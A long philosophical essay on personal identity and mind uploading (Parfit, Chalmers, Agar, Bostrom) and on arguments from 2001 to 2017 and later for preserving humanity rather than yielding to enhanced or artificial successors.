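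In the *combined spectrum*, surgeons replace Parfit's cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. If they replace only a few, he wakes up with one or two of her memories and a new liking for acting. If they replace all of them, the result is a copy of Garbo with no connection to him. There are many cases between these extremes, each hardly different from the next. Since Parfit clearly survives at one end and not at the other, either some tiny change makes the difference between life and death, or the question of whether he survives has no answer in some of the middle cases. No experiment could find the critical change, because a person's belief about who they are doesn't prove who they are.

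Parfit concludes that whether someone is still the same person has no answer in the middle cases. He compares these cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name, the same rules and some of the same members. Someone who knows those facts knows everything about what happened, so whether it is "the same club" is an empty question. A hidden sharp line between being the same person and being someone else would make sense if each person were a soul, or some other entity separate from brain and body. Parfit thinks this might have been true, but finds no good evidence for it.

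This resembles the old puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain ought to count as a heap. Parfit observes that people accept that "heap" is a vague word but do not think this way about themselves. Someone who learns that a person will wake up in agony tomorrow thinks that this person must either be them or not. Parfit argues that this natural belief is false.

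### Why two survivors are not a death

In a later chapter of the book, *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into the body of a different brother. People have survived with half a brain, so if one transplant worked and the other failed, he would survive. If both work, there are two people with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two different people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. He therefore thinks the best description is that neither is him. But his relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed, so he argues that the success of both should not count as a failure.

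He answers that people have reason to care about *relation R* rather than identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. He compares a person who regards division as death to someone who regards taking a drug that would double their years of life as death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run side by side.

The double transplant will probably always be impossible, but surgeons have come close to dividing a mind. To treat severe epilepsy, they cut the fibres connecting the two halves of a few patients' brains. In tests, each half seemed to have experiences that the other was unaware of. One patient complained that his left hand sometimes pushed his wife away when he embraced her. These cases count against the idea of an indivisible self, though they do not show that relation R is all that matters.

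The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between the two of us, not on whether a machine near Jupiter has just made another copy of me. Parfit accepts this as a requirement on what matters in survival and uses it to support his own view, arguing that a second copy changes whether the word "identity" applies but does not weaken the first copy's links to the original.

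On this view, a person who is thinking of becoming an upload should ask how much of their psychology would carry over, rather than worry about whether the upload would really be them. This is reassuring about accurate copying but much less so about radical enhancement, because psychological connectedness comes in degrees and a long enough series of changes can leave none of it.

### Chalmers on three ways to upload

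The philosopher David Chalmers applied these ideas to software minds in *The Singularity*, a long paper from 2010, and reprinted the relevant part as *Mind Uploading* (2014). He considers three methods:

- In *destructive uploading*, technicians freeze a brain, slice it and record each layer, then load the data into a computer model.
- In *gradual uploading*, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take their places one by one.
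- In *non-destructive uploading*, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves the original unharmed.

Survival then depends on whether the upload would be conscious, and on whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers's argument about consciousness assumes that each artificial part responds to every input exactly as the old part did. As the replacements accumulate, consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or a tiny part of one, would have ended it. If it faded, there would be people who had lost half their experience but still sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He finds both hard to believe, so he thinks consciousness would most probably remain. Karnofsky argues similarly on Cold Takes that if he noticed his thoughts growing dimmer he might mention it, but by assumption the replacement parts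 leave his behaviour unchanged.

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) takes seriously the possibility that this argument treats as absurd. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose implanted assistant supplies every forgotten name. The patient would pass every test and never discover the loss. If behaviour stays identical, then, neither side can use it to show whether consciousness has survived. Chalmers predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends have had part of their brains replaced and still act normally. He is probably right about what they would believe, but Agar points out that mortgage lenders have also been very convincing, so people's belief would not prove that their friends were still conscious.

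Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

His argument for pessimism starts with non-destructive uploading. In his example, technicians copy Dave and leave his body intact, which results in two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the one who keeps Dave's house and friends, which suggests that DigiDave is not Dave. If so, destroying BioDave would hardly turn DigiDave into Dave, so destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a copy.

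The argument for optimism starts with gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that replacing 1 percent would kill him, and the steps could be as small as one neuron. If Dave is the same person after each step, he is the same person after all of them. Suppose the surgeons then speed up the process to hours, minutes, or seconds. There is no obvious speed at which it becomes fatal, so even instant uploading seems to preserve him.

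Both arguments look valid and their conclusions conflict, so at least one premise is false. An optimist can say that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which would be DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. But then Dave's survival depends on what happens to a different body. Chalmers thinks the optimist should instead treat copying as a kind of division, as in Parfit's transplant, so that Dave survives in both. This leaves open which of them owns Dave's house. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. A ship is arguably still the same ship after its owners replace every plank over many years, while a duplicate they build from scratch is a new one.

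Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. He is reasonably confident that a person survives gradual uploading. In a 2009 survey he cites of 931 professional philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31 percent towards the view that they die. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 percent favoured survival and 22 percent death, compared with 12 percent and 70 percent among those who held a biological view.

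His preferred method is also the furthest from existing technology. Nobody can replace living neurons one at a time with working equivalents, and current brain-mapping methods lead towards destructive uploading.

### Agar's wager

Someone who cannot settle these questions might still have to decide whether to upload. Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, treats the decision as a bet on which of two thinkers is right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to think and feel, while the philosopher John Searle denies that any computer can think merely by running a program. Searle imagines himself in a closed room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside believe he understands Chinese, though he understands none of it. He thinks computers likewise follow rules without understanding.

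Agar argues that even someone who is 80 percent confident that Kurzweil is right should refuse to upload, because a person who refuses stays alive whether Kurzweil or Searle is right. Someone who uploads and lets the technicians destroy the old brain gets a longer and more intelligent life if Kurzweil is right, but dies if Searle is right.

A little algebra shows what he has to establish. Let p be the chance that uploading kills, S the value of staying biological and U the value of a successful upload, as the person judges them beforehand, with death counting as zero. Uploading is the better bet when

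(1 − p) × U > S, or U/S > 1/(1 − p).

If p is 20 percent, the uploaded life has to be more than 1.25 times as good as the biological one. The possible gains from uploading sound far larger than 25 percent, so the wager works only if they are worth much less than they sound.

Agar defends that claim with an analogy to a lottery. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is $100,000 in both cases. The first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, he argues, if people could stay healthy for centuries, learn languages easily and play better bridge, few of their present desires would require uploading. Radical enhancement could even remove some of those desires. Parents would be as horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children's safety as to learn that they would soon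 be unable to protect them.

He also assumes that medicine will extend biological lives before uploading arrives, which gives people who refuse much more to lose. He makes an exception for terminally ill people, whose S is close to zero.

The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might cause death cannot guide action, because too many actions fall under it. He also thought Agar had overestimated the risk. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar first made the argument in his book *Humanity's End*, and the two debated it in the journal *AI & Society*, where Agar answered Levy in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012).

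Levy's first objection defeats the claim that any chance of death makes uploading irrational. It is weaker against the argument in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, where Agar concedes that a tiny chance might not make uploading irrational. People cross roads because the risk is minute, but few would accept a one-in-five chance of dying in an operation they did not need. The argument therefore depends on the size of the risk, which rests on a philosophical disagreement that no test seems able to resolve.

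The risk also has two parts, since an upload might not be conscious, and a conscious upload might not be the same person. If someone gives an upload an 80 percent chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload a 70 percent chance of being them, their chance of survival is 56 percent. The uploaded life would then have to be almost 1.8 times as good as the life they give up to be worth the risk. Someone who agrees with Parfit would mostly ignore whether the upload is the same person.

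Competition from uploads could make uploading the better choice by making biological life worse, even if uploading became no safer. Suppose a person faces a 20 percent risk of death from uploading and considers the uploaded life 1.1 times as good as the biological one. Uploading is then worth 0.88 on average, against 1 for staying biological, so they refuse. If competition reduces the value of staying to 0.8, the same person should accept.

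### Growing up as a model for change

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) is more hopeful about enhancement. He calls a being *posthuman* if it has at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He discusses healthy lifespan, intellect and emotion. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He sets aside whether the change is feasible, safe or good for society.

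He asks the reader to imagine the process from the inside, in a story where nothing looks like a death. At first a bad knee heals, difficult books start to make sense and friends find you better company. Much later, you celebrate your 170th birthday, speak a language that grew out of English and play games that no unaltered human could follow.

A life can be excellent without being a life that you could live. Bostrom supposes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. Bloggs could still lose by turning into Haydn, because he would have to give up all his memories, goals and skills, and arguably nobody would be left who was Bloggs. Becoming posthuman is different, since a person could keep those things and add to them. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if:

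- the person gains capacities without losing old ones, and can still use the old ones from time to time;
- the change is gradual, and the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- they keep their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships;
- they can make sense of the change as part of their own life story.

The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because the person at the end would share no memories or plans with the person at the start. Bostrom answers that people can form plans that take centuries, and that better memory would solve the problem of forgetting. He adds that Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults do not remember being infants and infants have no plans for middle age. Either growing up preserves identity, in which case equally large changes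 later in life can too, or it destroys identity in some strict sense, in which case that kind of loss is no misfortune.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a great change must amount to death, but a weaker reason to choose such a change. A two-year-old has hardly any considered values to lose, while an adult may have a marriage, a faith or a cause. Bostrom grants that a Mr Bloggs, whose wife does not want him to become posthuman, might lose more by breaking his commitment to her than he would gain, but regards such cases as special. Children also grow up among adults who have already made the change and can tell them what it is like, whereas the first people to become posthuman would have nobody to ask.

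His conditions are also demanding. The uploads in Hanson's economy who change themselves to stay in work might meet few of them, because competition rewards people for giving up capacities that earn no money, and a change made to avoid ruin is not freely chosen in the ordinary sense.

### How small steps add up

Chalmers thinks a person can survive even a complete redesign of their mind, provided engineers change one component at a time and each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. If each step preserves 99 percent of what remains of the original person's memories, character and values, the share left after n steps is 0.99ⁿ.

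| Steps | Share of the original left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

At one step a month, 300 steps take twenty-five years. At one a day, they take less than ten months.

The person at the end is continuous with the person at the start, because every step keeps far more than the half of direct links that strong connectedness requires. But only about 5 percent of the direct links between the start and the end remain. Someone who thinks continuity is enough for survival will say that this person survived. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more, and on his view most of what made survival worth wanting may be gone.

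The calculation assumes that every part of a person is equally likely to change and that nothing lost comes back. If 40 percent of the person were protected, about 43 percent would remain after 300 steps. The calculation also does not apply to Dave's 100 months of surgery. He loses every original neuron, but if the circuits work as Chalmers assumes, he keeps all his memories and character. Small steps are a problem for people who alter their minds, whether those minds run on neurons or chips.

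A person might approve every step of a transformation and still become someone they would not have agreed to become at the start. Suppose a woman cares about her children, her religion and mathematics, and each step makes her slightly better at mathematics and slightly less interested in everything else. Each exchange seems fair to her, because by then she cares a little more about what she gains and a little less about what she loses. After 300 steps she is delighted with the result. But nobody asked the original woman whether she wanted to become someone who did not care about her children, and she would very probably have refused.

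Her later delight is poor evidence, because the process would have made her content with almost any direction it took. Her delight would count for more if she had changed her mind by learning something, because she could then give reasons that her earlier self could have weighed. If an engineer had reduced her interest in other people, she would have no such reasons to give.

Nobody at twenty approves the person they will be at sixty, and most people do not regard that as a disaster. They accept a way of changing, through experience, argument and affection, without knowing where it leads, much as citizens can approve a constitution without approving every law that a later parliament will pass. A person could approve a course of enhancement on similar terms, with slow steps, a way back and friends who have the right to call a halt. An upload could even store a copy of its original self and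 wake it occasionally to ask its opinion, although the copy would also be a person and might not want to be paused again. Without such safeguards, 300 successive approvals show only that each of 300 slightly different people approved of the next. Approving every step can justify the end point if the person approved the process at the start and was able to stop it throughout.

### What people count as the core of a person

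Losing 1 percent of oneself might mean forgetting some telephone numbers or becoming a little crueller. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on which changes people mind most. The researchers asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various social, emotional and intellectual abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people considered fundamental to the self, such as ease in company, than traits that seemed less so, such as memory. But when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they already were, participants became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones.

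In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments on what makes someone seem like the same person. In one, participants read about a man who had a brain transplant after an accident. Different groups read that he had lost different faculties, such as the ability to recognise objects, his memories or his moral conscience, and judged whether he was still himself. In another, participants judged how much a pill that altered a single trait would change a person. Across the experiments, moral traits mattered most. Memories also mattered, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, while perception and basic mental skills mattered least.

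If these judgements are typical, people might accept an upload that had forgotten much but kept its conscience, and reject one that remembered everything but had become callous. Locke's emphasis on memory would then be a poor guide to what friends and families look for. People would probably first agree to enhance memory and concentration, which employers also pay for.

The experiments are weaker evidence about survival. A participant who says the man is "not the same person" may mean only that his character has changed, as people say of a friend after a divorce. That is a judgement about qualitative identity, and the man could still be alive and numerically the same person. The advertising result also suggests that reluctance depends partly on how the change is described, and a company selling enhancements would choose its description carefully.

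The stories researchers tell also influence the answers they get. A 2023 study of attitudes to uploading, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, used a story in which tiny robots replace a scientist's neurons one by one, his body collapses and he wakes inside a computer. The researchers had the body die so that participants would not think about two copies of the same mind, which is what makes Parfit's second trip to Mars so troubling. The study also found that people's beliefs about an afterlife helped predict whether they approved of uploading.

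Philosophers face a similar difficulty with their own reactions to imagined cases. The logician W. V. Quine doubted that words such as "same person" have any fixed meaning in circumstances nobody has met. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit accepts that imagined cases cannot show what is true. He uses them to find out what people believe, then asks whether those beliefs are defensible. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to find out what larger groups believe. The results can show what people would grieve for if someone they loved lost it, which is a good reason to protect it. But a majority who feel sure that a process is safe could still be wrong about whether anyone survives it.

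## The case for keeping humanity as it is, 2001–2017

Between 2001 and 2017, several philosophers tried to explain why humanity might have good reason not to make way for better successors, and why a person might have good reason to refuse to become an upload or an expanded human, even if they would survive the change and end up cleverer and happier. They tried to do this without claiming that humans are the best possible beings.

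The argument was at first about altering human genes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that people whose parents had designed their genes could not regard their lives as their own, or themselves as their designers' equals. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama based equal rights on a shared human nature and warned that altering it could undermine those rights. Michael Sandel, a philosopher at Harvard, objected in *The Case against Perfection* (2004) to the wish for mastery, and thought parents should accept their children as gifts and stay open to what they had not chosen.

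Critics replied to each argument. Nobody chooses their own genes, and parents already shape their children through upbringing. Humans differ greatly in strength and intelligence and still have equal rights, so equality does not seem to require equal natures. Sandel welcomed medicine, so his argument depends on a firm line between healing a child and improving one. All three arguments also concern relations among humans, between parents and children or between citizens, so they have little bearing on native AI minds, which could take over decisions without anyone altering human genes.

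### The reversal test

Many opponents of enhancement predict that its effects would be bad. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that such predictions often come from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite, among other evidence, a survey that offered California electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their service, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

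Their main example is a safe treatment that raises everyone's intelligence. Suppose a critic thinks this would make the world worse, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. The test is to ask the critic whether *lowering* everyone's intelligence would make the world better. Most critics would say no. They must then believe that the present level is a peak, where a small change in either direction would make the world worse. Only a few possible levels can be peaks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were already on one. A critic who cannot explain the coincidence has reason to suspect bias.

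Natural selection can explain why some human traits are already close to their best value, as is probably true of the size of the heart relative to the body. This explanation is less plausible for intelligence, because people now need to read, calculate and concentrate on abstract material, and because large brains no longer carry the same risk of starvation or death in childbirth. A critic could also point to the difficulties of changing a trait, or to unknown dangers.

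Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the *double reversal test*, to deal with those worries. It works like this, with invented scores:

- The average person scores 100 on some measure of intelligence. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water and lowers the average to 95.
- Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. People take it, and the average returns to 100.
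- Years later the chemical starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, the average will rise to 105.

Hardly anyone would add more poison to the water to keep the average at 100. But a society at 105 is in the same position as one that was never poisoned and took the therapy anyway. Someone who would let the average rise to 105 in the story has therefore judged that the benefits outweigh the costs and risks, and should favour the therapy even without the poisoning.

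This argument is good for modest improvements but weaker for large ones. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very big changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argued that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet the burden of proof.

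The test hardly applies to displacement. It works only for a quantity that can move in both directions, and humans already make nearly all the large decisions on Earth, so their share can barely rise. Preferring one end of a scale is not a suspicious coincidence. For example, wanting no lead in drinking water does not suggest bias, even though the amount cannot go below zero. The test also concerns only predictions about consequences, and some defenders of humanity make no such predictions.

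### Williams on taking sides

The philosopher Peter Singer regards a preference for humans simply because they are human as a prejudice like racism. He popularised the psychologist Richard Ryder's word for it, *speciesism*. As *Science and Speciesism* explains, the charge depends on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. The same pain counts equally in a pig and a child. Singer agrees that killing a person is usually worse than killing a pig, but only because persons are self-aware, rational and able to direct their own lives. An artificial mind could in principle have all these capacities, so the charge can also be made against people who prefer humans to digital life. *Should The Future Be Human?* recounts that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for this preference in 2015.

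In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) argued that a preference for humans need only express that humans are important *to us*, not that they matter more to the universe. He thought that nothing matters to the universe, because it has no point of view. In his view, people who feel crushed by the size of the cosmos are also mistaken, because they imagine humanity failing a test that does not exist.

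Williams also denied that the preference for human beings resembles racism. Racists who were challenged to justify themselves rarely offered "he's black" as a complete reason. They invented claims about intelligence or character, which were false and served to keep them in power. "It's a human being", by contrast, can be a complete reason. Rescuers who hear that people are trapped in a burning building do not first ask how rational each of them is, and they have no hidden theory of human superiority. Williams asked why self-awareness and rationality should be relevant to how we treat a creature when being human is not. People do value those capacities, but they also value human beings. If the answer is that the world is better for containing rational creatures, it again relies on the universe's point of view.

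Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much suffering and happiness result, often correct for bias by imagining an impartial observer who feels every creature's suffering equally. Williams argued that feeling all the pain on Earth as vividly as one's own would be unendurable, and that anyone really guided by the experience would destroy the planet to stop it. He concluded that we can stay sane only if we care more about some creatures than others. However, his observer feels only suffering, and one who also felt every creature's pleasures might well choose to spare the planet.

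The essay's final example, about visitors from space, is the most relevant to AI successors. The visitors are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to remove some human peculiarities painlessly. Some people want to collaborate and others to resist. Williams thought the resisters could appeal to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already use whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. People rarely have to explain this idea, because no other animal can dispute it.

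Williams then supposed that the visitors, after careful study, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Collaborators who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their reluctance was another selfish prejudice. At that point, he wrote, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

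The question is powerful, but a segregationist could ask it too, an objection that *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, attributes to the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu also thinks that Williams underestimated the similarity to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is. Williams's best answer is that oppressed people can demand reasons from their oppressors, whereas animals never will, so "how should we treat them?" is the only question humans can ask about animals. But this answer does not work for the visitors or for an AI system that can argue. Williams accepted this, writing that anyone who saw only a question of how to treat the visitors would have badly underestimated the problem. Against a successor that can ask for reasons, his case therefore depends entirely on loyalty, and he admitted that loyalty to a group has often come with lies about outsiders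 and with violence.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* also object that someone can think humans matter no more than other creatures without taking the universe's point of view, because this too is a judgement made from a human standpoint. The objection seems right. Williams shows that people can side with humanity without being confused, but he does not show that those who refuse are confused.

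Loyalty also has limits. Most people think a mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but may not kill the stranger's child for its organs. By the same standard, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to hand over power to successors, but not tormenting them. Williams's argument supports human authority more directly than most others. Under the visitors' first plan, nobody dies and the species survives in comfort, but the resisters would lose their way of life and the right to run it.

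### Cohen on existing value

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford who spent most of his career on Marx and equality, defended conservatism in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). He argued for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. People who value a painting only for its beauty, or a friend only for their kindness, will exchange them when a more beautiful painting or a kinder friend comes along. Cohen thought that such people fail to value the painting or the friend in particular.

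Cohen distinguished two reasons to keep something. An object has *particular value* if it is good in itself and people should therefore cherish that very object. It has *personal value* if someone has a special relation to it, as a bride has to her wedding dress. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should not have broken up the statue even if he could have used its rare stone to carve an *Eve* that everyone agreed was finer.

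Cohen applied the idea to people. In a passage that Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu quote, he imagines a man who steadily replaces defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls the scene "ghastly". He would not want to use genetic engineering to remove envy from human nature, because people's faults are part of what makes them the creatures they cherish. He argues for preserving human beings as they are because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us".

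Cohen's argument avoids a weakness of older appeals to human nature, which is that if evolution had no purpose, it is hard to see why we should respect its results. He holds that human nature deserves protection because it is good and already exists. On his view, if humans had evolved to be quite different, that other nature would have been the one to keep.

In reply, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argue that the bias leaves room for a great deal of enhancement. Some enhancements keep valuable things in existence for longer. In one of their examples, Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting what he had not done, takes a drug that gives him thirty more years without ageing, which preserves a valuable person. In another, Charles is so envious that his marriage is failing, and when therapy does not help, he takes a drug against envy. He loses something that Cohen wanted humanity to keep, but saves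 a marriage that he values far more.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu add that things can change without losing what makes them what they are. All Souls, Cohen's old college, was still All Souls after it installed plumbing and electricity. A glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would be a different kind of change, even if it took a century to build. They call a change *organic* if it continues the form, function and history of the thing, though they admit they cannot define this exactly. They think some radical alterations, such as ensuring that all future babies were girls, would fail the test. A parent who hopes a child will improve does not love the child any less, so the wish to improve humanity need not be disloyal.

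Their reply concerns people who want to improve humanity, and it barely affects Cohen's objection to *replacing* it. A couple who have their old dog put down and adopt a better one have not improved the old dog. The conservative bias is therefore a weak objection to expanding humans moderately, a stronger one to altering them radically, and the strongest to letting native AI minds supersede people because the AIs would be wiser or happier.

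Cohen accepted that a sufficiently valuable replacement could justify the loss of an existing thing, though people should still regret it. Suppose, using figures that are not Cohen's, that a human future is worth 100 and the bias towards existing things adds 50. People should then turn down a successor civilisation worth 140 and accept one worth 200. Someone who expects trillions of blissful digital minds is claiming a gain far too large for a fixed bonus to offset. To resist that claim, a defender of humanity would have to make the bonus grow with the value of the replacement, or deny that values of this kind can be added together.

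The bias towards existing things of value would also apply to whatever replaced them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out that if Michelangelo had destroyed *David* and carved *Eve*, it would then have been wrong to destroy *Eve* for something better. Once successors existed, the same principle would count against sacrificing them to bring back the old humanity.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Cohen found a new kind of value. If Michelangelo had finished *Eve* only yesterday, destroying it for a better statue would seem much less terrible, which suggests that people are really defending *David*'s history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as valuable. *Conservatism Reconsidered* agrees that Cohen's own cases do not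 prove his thesis, but offers another, with matched histories, that supports the thesis for anyone who shares his attitude. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that breaking an attachment hurts.

These explanations differ in how long they would protect humanity. Humanity's history will always have happened, though successors could honour it in a museum. Attachment protects humanity only while somebody is attached to it, so this reason for keeping humans would weaken with each generation if people gradually came to prefer the company of machines.

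### Why humanity should go on

In Cohen's argument, existing people have particular value, but people who will be born in 2300 do not exist yet, so it is unclear why anyone should insist that they be human. One way to close this gap is to treat humanity itself as the valuable thing.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. According to the first, the more happy lives there are, the better. According to the second, which Frick develops, humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake, and the right response to something with such value is to sustain it. Similarly, people who admire a species of whale want it to survive, but they don't necessarily want as many whales as possible.

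The two reasons lead to opposite conclusions about successors. If happy lives are what count, and digital minds could live more of them on the same resources, replacing humans might be an improvement. But if humanity has final value, no number of happy digital minds can substitute for it.

Many people who reject the first reason hold that creating an extra happy person is in itself neither good nor bad. Frick calls this the intuition of neutrality and discusses an objection from the economist and philosopher John Broome, who calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out real harms. The following example shows how, using numbers to represent how good each life is.

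| World | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | does not exist |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

According to the intuition, B is neither better nor worse than A. If it is right to add up gains and losses, C is better than B, because Bob gains 3 and Ann loses only 1. C therefore cannot be worse than A, because then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that Ann has lost something and Bob exists, and Bob's existence was supposed to be neutral.

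If humanity takes Ann's place and digital minds take Bob's, even someone who saw no value in creating happy successors would have to accept that their existence could cancel out a harm to humans. One way to resist this uncomfortable conclusion is to deny that Bob's gains can make up for Ann's losses when Ann was there first.

Frick's argument would justify great efforts to prevent extinction, but it requires little else. A few million people living on one planet would keep humanity in existence, even if successors governed everything around them. It is also unclear what would count as humanity continuing, for example whether the thing Frick values would survive if people turned into uploads over several centuries.

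The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler started from what people care about now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine living a full life knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die peacefully. In another version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler conjectured that most people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see no point in work that would take fifty years to help anyone, and even novels and history could seem hollow. He observed that people accept their own deaths yet carry on quite cheerfully, so in this respect the lives of strangers not yet born seem to matter more to them than their own survival. He also thought that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

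Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, replied that people could still find value in their present lives and would have reason to look after one another. A nurse's work would be just as useful to her patients. Scheffler's conjecture is a prediction about psychology, and people might adjust, as many do after learning that they are terminally ill.

The harder question for Scheffler's argument is whether future generations must be human. A cancer researcher needs future people to cure, but a mathematician needs only someone who will understand the proof and build on it, which an artificial mind could do. The argument therefore supports preserving humanity's projects and traditions, but supports preserving the species only where a project depends on it. Moravec's mind children would comfort the mathematician if they cared about mathematics, but would be less comfort to a grandmother who wants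 someone to say the family's prayers and mean them.

### Agar on goods that belong to human lives

Agar's wager against uploading rested on the risk of death, but he also had an objection that would apply even if uploading were safe. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that he distinguished whether someone survives a change from "what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable". A person might survive a radical enhancement but lose most of what they were living for.

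In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar defended what he called *species-relativism*, the view that some experiences and ways of life are rightly precious to members of one species but may be worth nothing to members of another. A posthuman might be right to find human marriage dull. That would not show that a human husband is wrong to treasure his marriage, or that he has any reason to become a creature that wouldn't treasure it.

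*Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) develops the idea with a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Suppose a child learns chess because an adult gives her sweets for playing. The sweets are an *external* good, which she could get in other ways. If she comes to enjoy planning an attack, that enjoyment is an *internal* good, which she can get only by playing chess. Agar thought that enhancement can keep increasing external goods long after it has begun to reduce internal ones. A person with an engine in place of legs would cover the marathon course much faster than any runner, but would lose the internal goods that make a marathon worth running.

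He accepted moderate enhancements because they leave people able to imagine one another's achievements. A club runner, for example, can imagine roughly what it is like to be an Olympic champion. Radical enhancements break that connection. Chess supports his argument, since the games most people follow are still between humans, even though computers have played far better than any human for many years.

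One reply is that new beings would have internal goods of their own, perhaps better ones. Agar could agree and still deny that this gives present humans a reason to change. Bostrom's comparison with growing up is harder for him to answer, because children also give up games they love for pleasures they cannot yet understand, and nobody thinks they should refuse to grow up. Agar's argument also applies less well to some enhancements than others. A woman who stopped ageing at forty could go on loving the same people and caring about the same work, so a person might reject radical cognitive enhancement on Agar's grounds and still want a much longer life.

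Agar's argument should fail where the external good is what matters. Patients want a cure and do not much mind who finds it. A society could therefore keep its marathons and marriages and let machines do the medical research, preserving the human way of life but not human authority. Whether that is enough depends on whether self-government is itself an internal good. Voters who want only sensible policies lose nothing when a wiser mind chooses for them, but if part of the value of self-government lies in arguing, deciding and living with the result, good policies chosen by others cannot replace it.

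### Preferring one's own family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025) restates the case with almost no philosophical theory. She concedes that it would be hard to defend a theory of value on which only biological humans count. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists deny this preference altogether.

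She would accept very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation came from the last and approved of the next. Human ancestors went through something like this. She contrasts it with a case in which chimpanzees raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and virtuous, painlessly sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. She might even accept a high-speed simulation of her uploaded family and their descendants if it was faithful and everyone along the way lived a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not only as a means to grandchildren. If extinction were nearly certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

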